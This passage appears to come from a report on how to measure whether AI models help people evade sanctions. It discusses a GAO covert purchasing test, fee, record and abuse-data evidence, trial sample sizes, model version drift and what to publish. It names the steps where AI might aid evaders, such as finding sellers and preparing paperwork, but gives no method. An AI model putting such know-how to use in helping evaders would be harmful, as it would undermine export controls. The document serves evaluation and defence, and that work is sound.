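Only an official body could safely go that far. In *Military and Dual-Use Technology* (2009), the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which works for Congress, describes how its investigators used invented people and a bogus front company to buy sensitive goods inside the United States. They then worked with foreign police to mail harmless dummy versions abroad, and nobody stopped them. GAO had no comparison group, so its test couldn't have measured uplift even if AI had been involved. A government could add one by randomly choosing which approaches its investigators prepare with AI. GAO's investigators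 succeeded without AI, which suggests that the government should pick goods and sellers with strict checks, so that AI has some room to help.

### Prices, records and abuse reports

Researchers can also look for uplift in what evaders and facilitators have already done. This avoids the artificial conditions of a trial, but AI use was not randomized, so it is harder to know what caused any change.

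| Evidence | What it could identify | What confounds it | What law or ethics rules out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents' fees over time | Whether paid help gets cheaper when AI improves | Bank crackdowns, competition, exchange rates | Paying for a banned deal to learn the real price |
| Leaked or seized records | A real network's hours, mistakes and rejected payments | Growth or new staff when it adopted AI, altered files | Commissioning a theft, exposing customers, using seized files without permission |
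| AI providers' abuse data | What detected evaders ask for, and how often | Undetected accounts, no view of the bank's decision | Leaving known evaders' accounts open as a comparison group |

A sudden change in access to AI would make fees more informative. *The Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Market Equilibrium* (2023) treated the leak of an image-generating model as a natural experiment because the market had no chance to prepare for it. If an AI provider suddenly cut off a region, researchers could compare fees there for services that involve a lot of paperwork with fees for services that mostly involve moving cash.

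Even then, a saving on clerical work would be hard to detect. In the earlier example, it would lower a 3% fee to no less than 2.76%. If quotes varied with a standard deviation of one percentage point, researchers would need about 270 independent quotes from before the change and 270 from after it to detect that difference. Real quotes aren't independent, since one bank crackdown can raise all of them in the same week. Researchers could use fees to detect AI replacing agents altogether, but probably not to detect AI helping agents with their forms.

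Internal records are more promising. If a network introduced AI translation for Chinese documents in March and Thai documents in June, researchers could use the Thai payments from March to June as a comparison and see whether rejections fell only for the Chinese ones. They would need dated records of the banks' decisions. Investigators who have seized such records could release totals without naming clerks or customers.

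Abuse data could become useful if a government combined it with payment records. If a network's payments slow down after an AI company closes its accounts, the model may have been helping. If they don't, the network may not have needed the model, or may have switched to another one the same day. Matching the data would need legal authority, because both sets contain private information about innocent people.

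### How many people would a trial need?

When successes are rare, trials need many participants. A trial would need about 335 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the increase from 2% to 6.3% at the usual 5% significance level, and about 570 at the stricter 0.5% level. Paskov and colleagues discussed 16 uplift studies with the researchers they interviewed, and the median study had 110 participants. In a trial of that size, with 55 people in each group, there would be a one in three chance that nobody in the control group succeeded.

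Testing each step separately takes far fewer people. A study could detect the rise from 50% to 90% in success at finding a seller with about 20 people in each group, and the rise from 40% to 70% in success at paperwork with about 40. Researchers would then have to combine these results with estimates for payment and transport, and check whether the steps are independent.

Romero-Severson and colleagues suggest another rule for choosing the size of the AI group: divide one by the chance that the actor gives up after a failure. For a determined attacker with a 1% chance of giving up, the group would need at least 100 people. The rule is meant for describing how people use AI, not for detecting a difference between groups. It also works badly for amateurs, because a shopkeeper with a 50% chance of giving up would require a group of only two.

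### Models that change during a study

One researcher told Paskov and colleagues that a model had started refusing more requests during a cybersecurity study, and that the earlier version was no longer available. If this happens halfway through a trial, early and late participants will have used different tools. *Principles and Guidelines* advises researchers to fix the model version in advance, which may require the provider's cooperation. A downloadable model is easier to keep unchanged, but it may be weaker than the models evaders can get.

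If the AI product is updated during the trial and everyone gets the update at the same time, researchers can still compare the groups fairly, but they will be measuring the effect of a changing product. Running both groups concurrently also helps, because the control group's search engine may change too. To deal with cheating, researchers can give the control group restricted laptops and, after the trial, let people admit to using AI without penalty.

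A trial's results may still be out of date by the time they are published. Romero-Severson and colleagues propose using a few large trials to identify the tasks where AI helps, then turning those tasks into standard tests that researchers can repeat cheaply on new models. Murray and colleagues ask experts to estimate how performance on such tests would change an attacker's chances. To check their baseline estimates, the researchers gave one cybersecurity expert 12 probabilities, three of them deliberately false, and the expert challenged all three. This result is encouraging, but it comes from one person, and few experts know both AI and trade finance.

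### What to publish

Three of the 16 studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed were unlikely to be published because of security or commercial concerns. One researcher complained that AI companies' reports often don't say whether participants had a day or a week. Omitting such details protects nobody and makes the results almost impossible to interpret.

For sanctions evasion, the public report could safely include who took part, how long they had, the model version, what the control group could use, and the results with their uncertainty. It should leave out the documents that passed, the features that reassured reviewers, and the names of the banks that accepted them. Paskov and colleagues suggest tiered access, in which approved readers see more than the public does. Regulators and the banks concerned could get the full files, preferably early enough to fix weak checks before the study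 is published.
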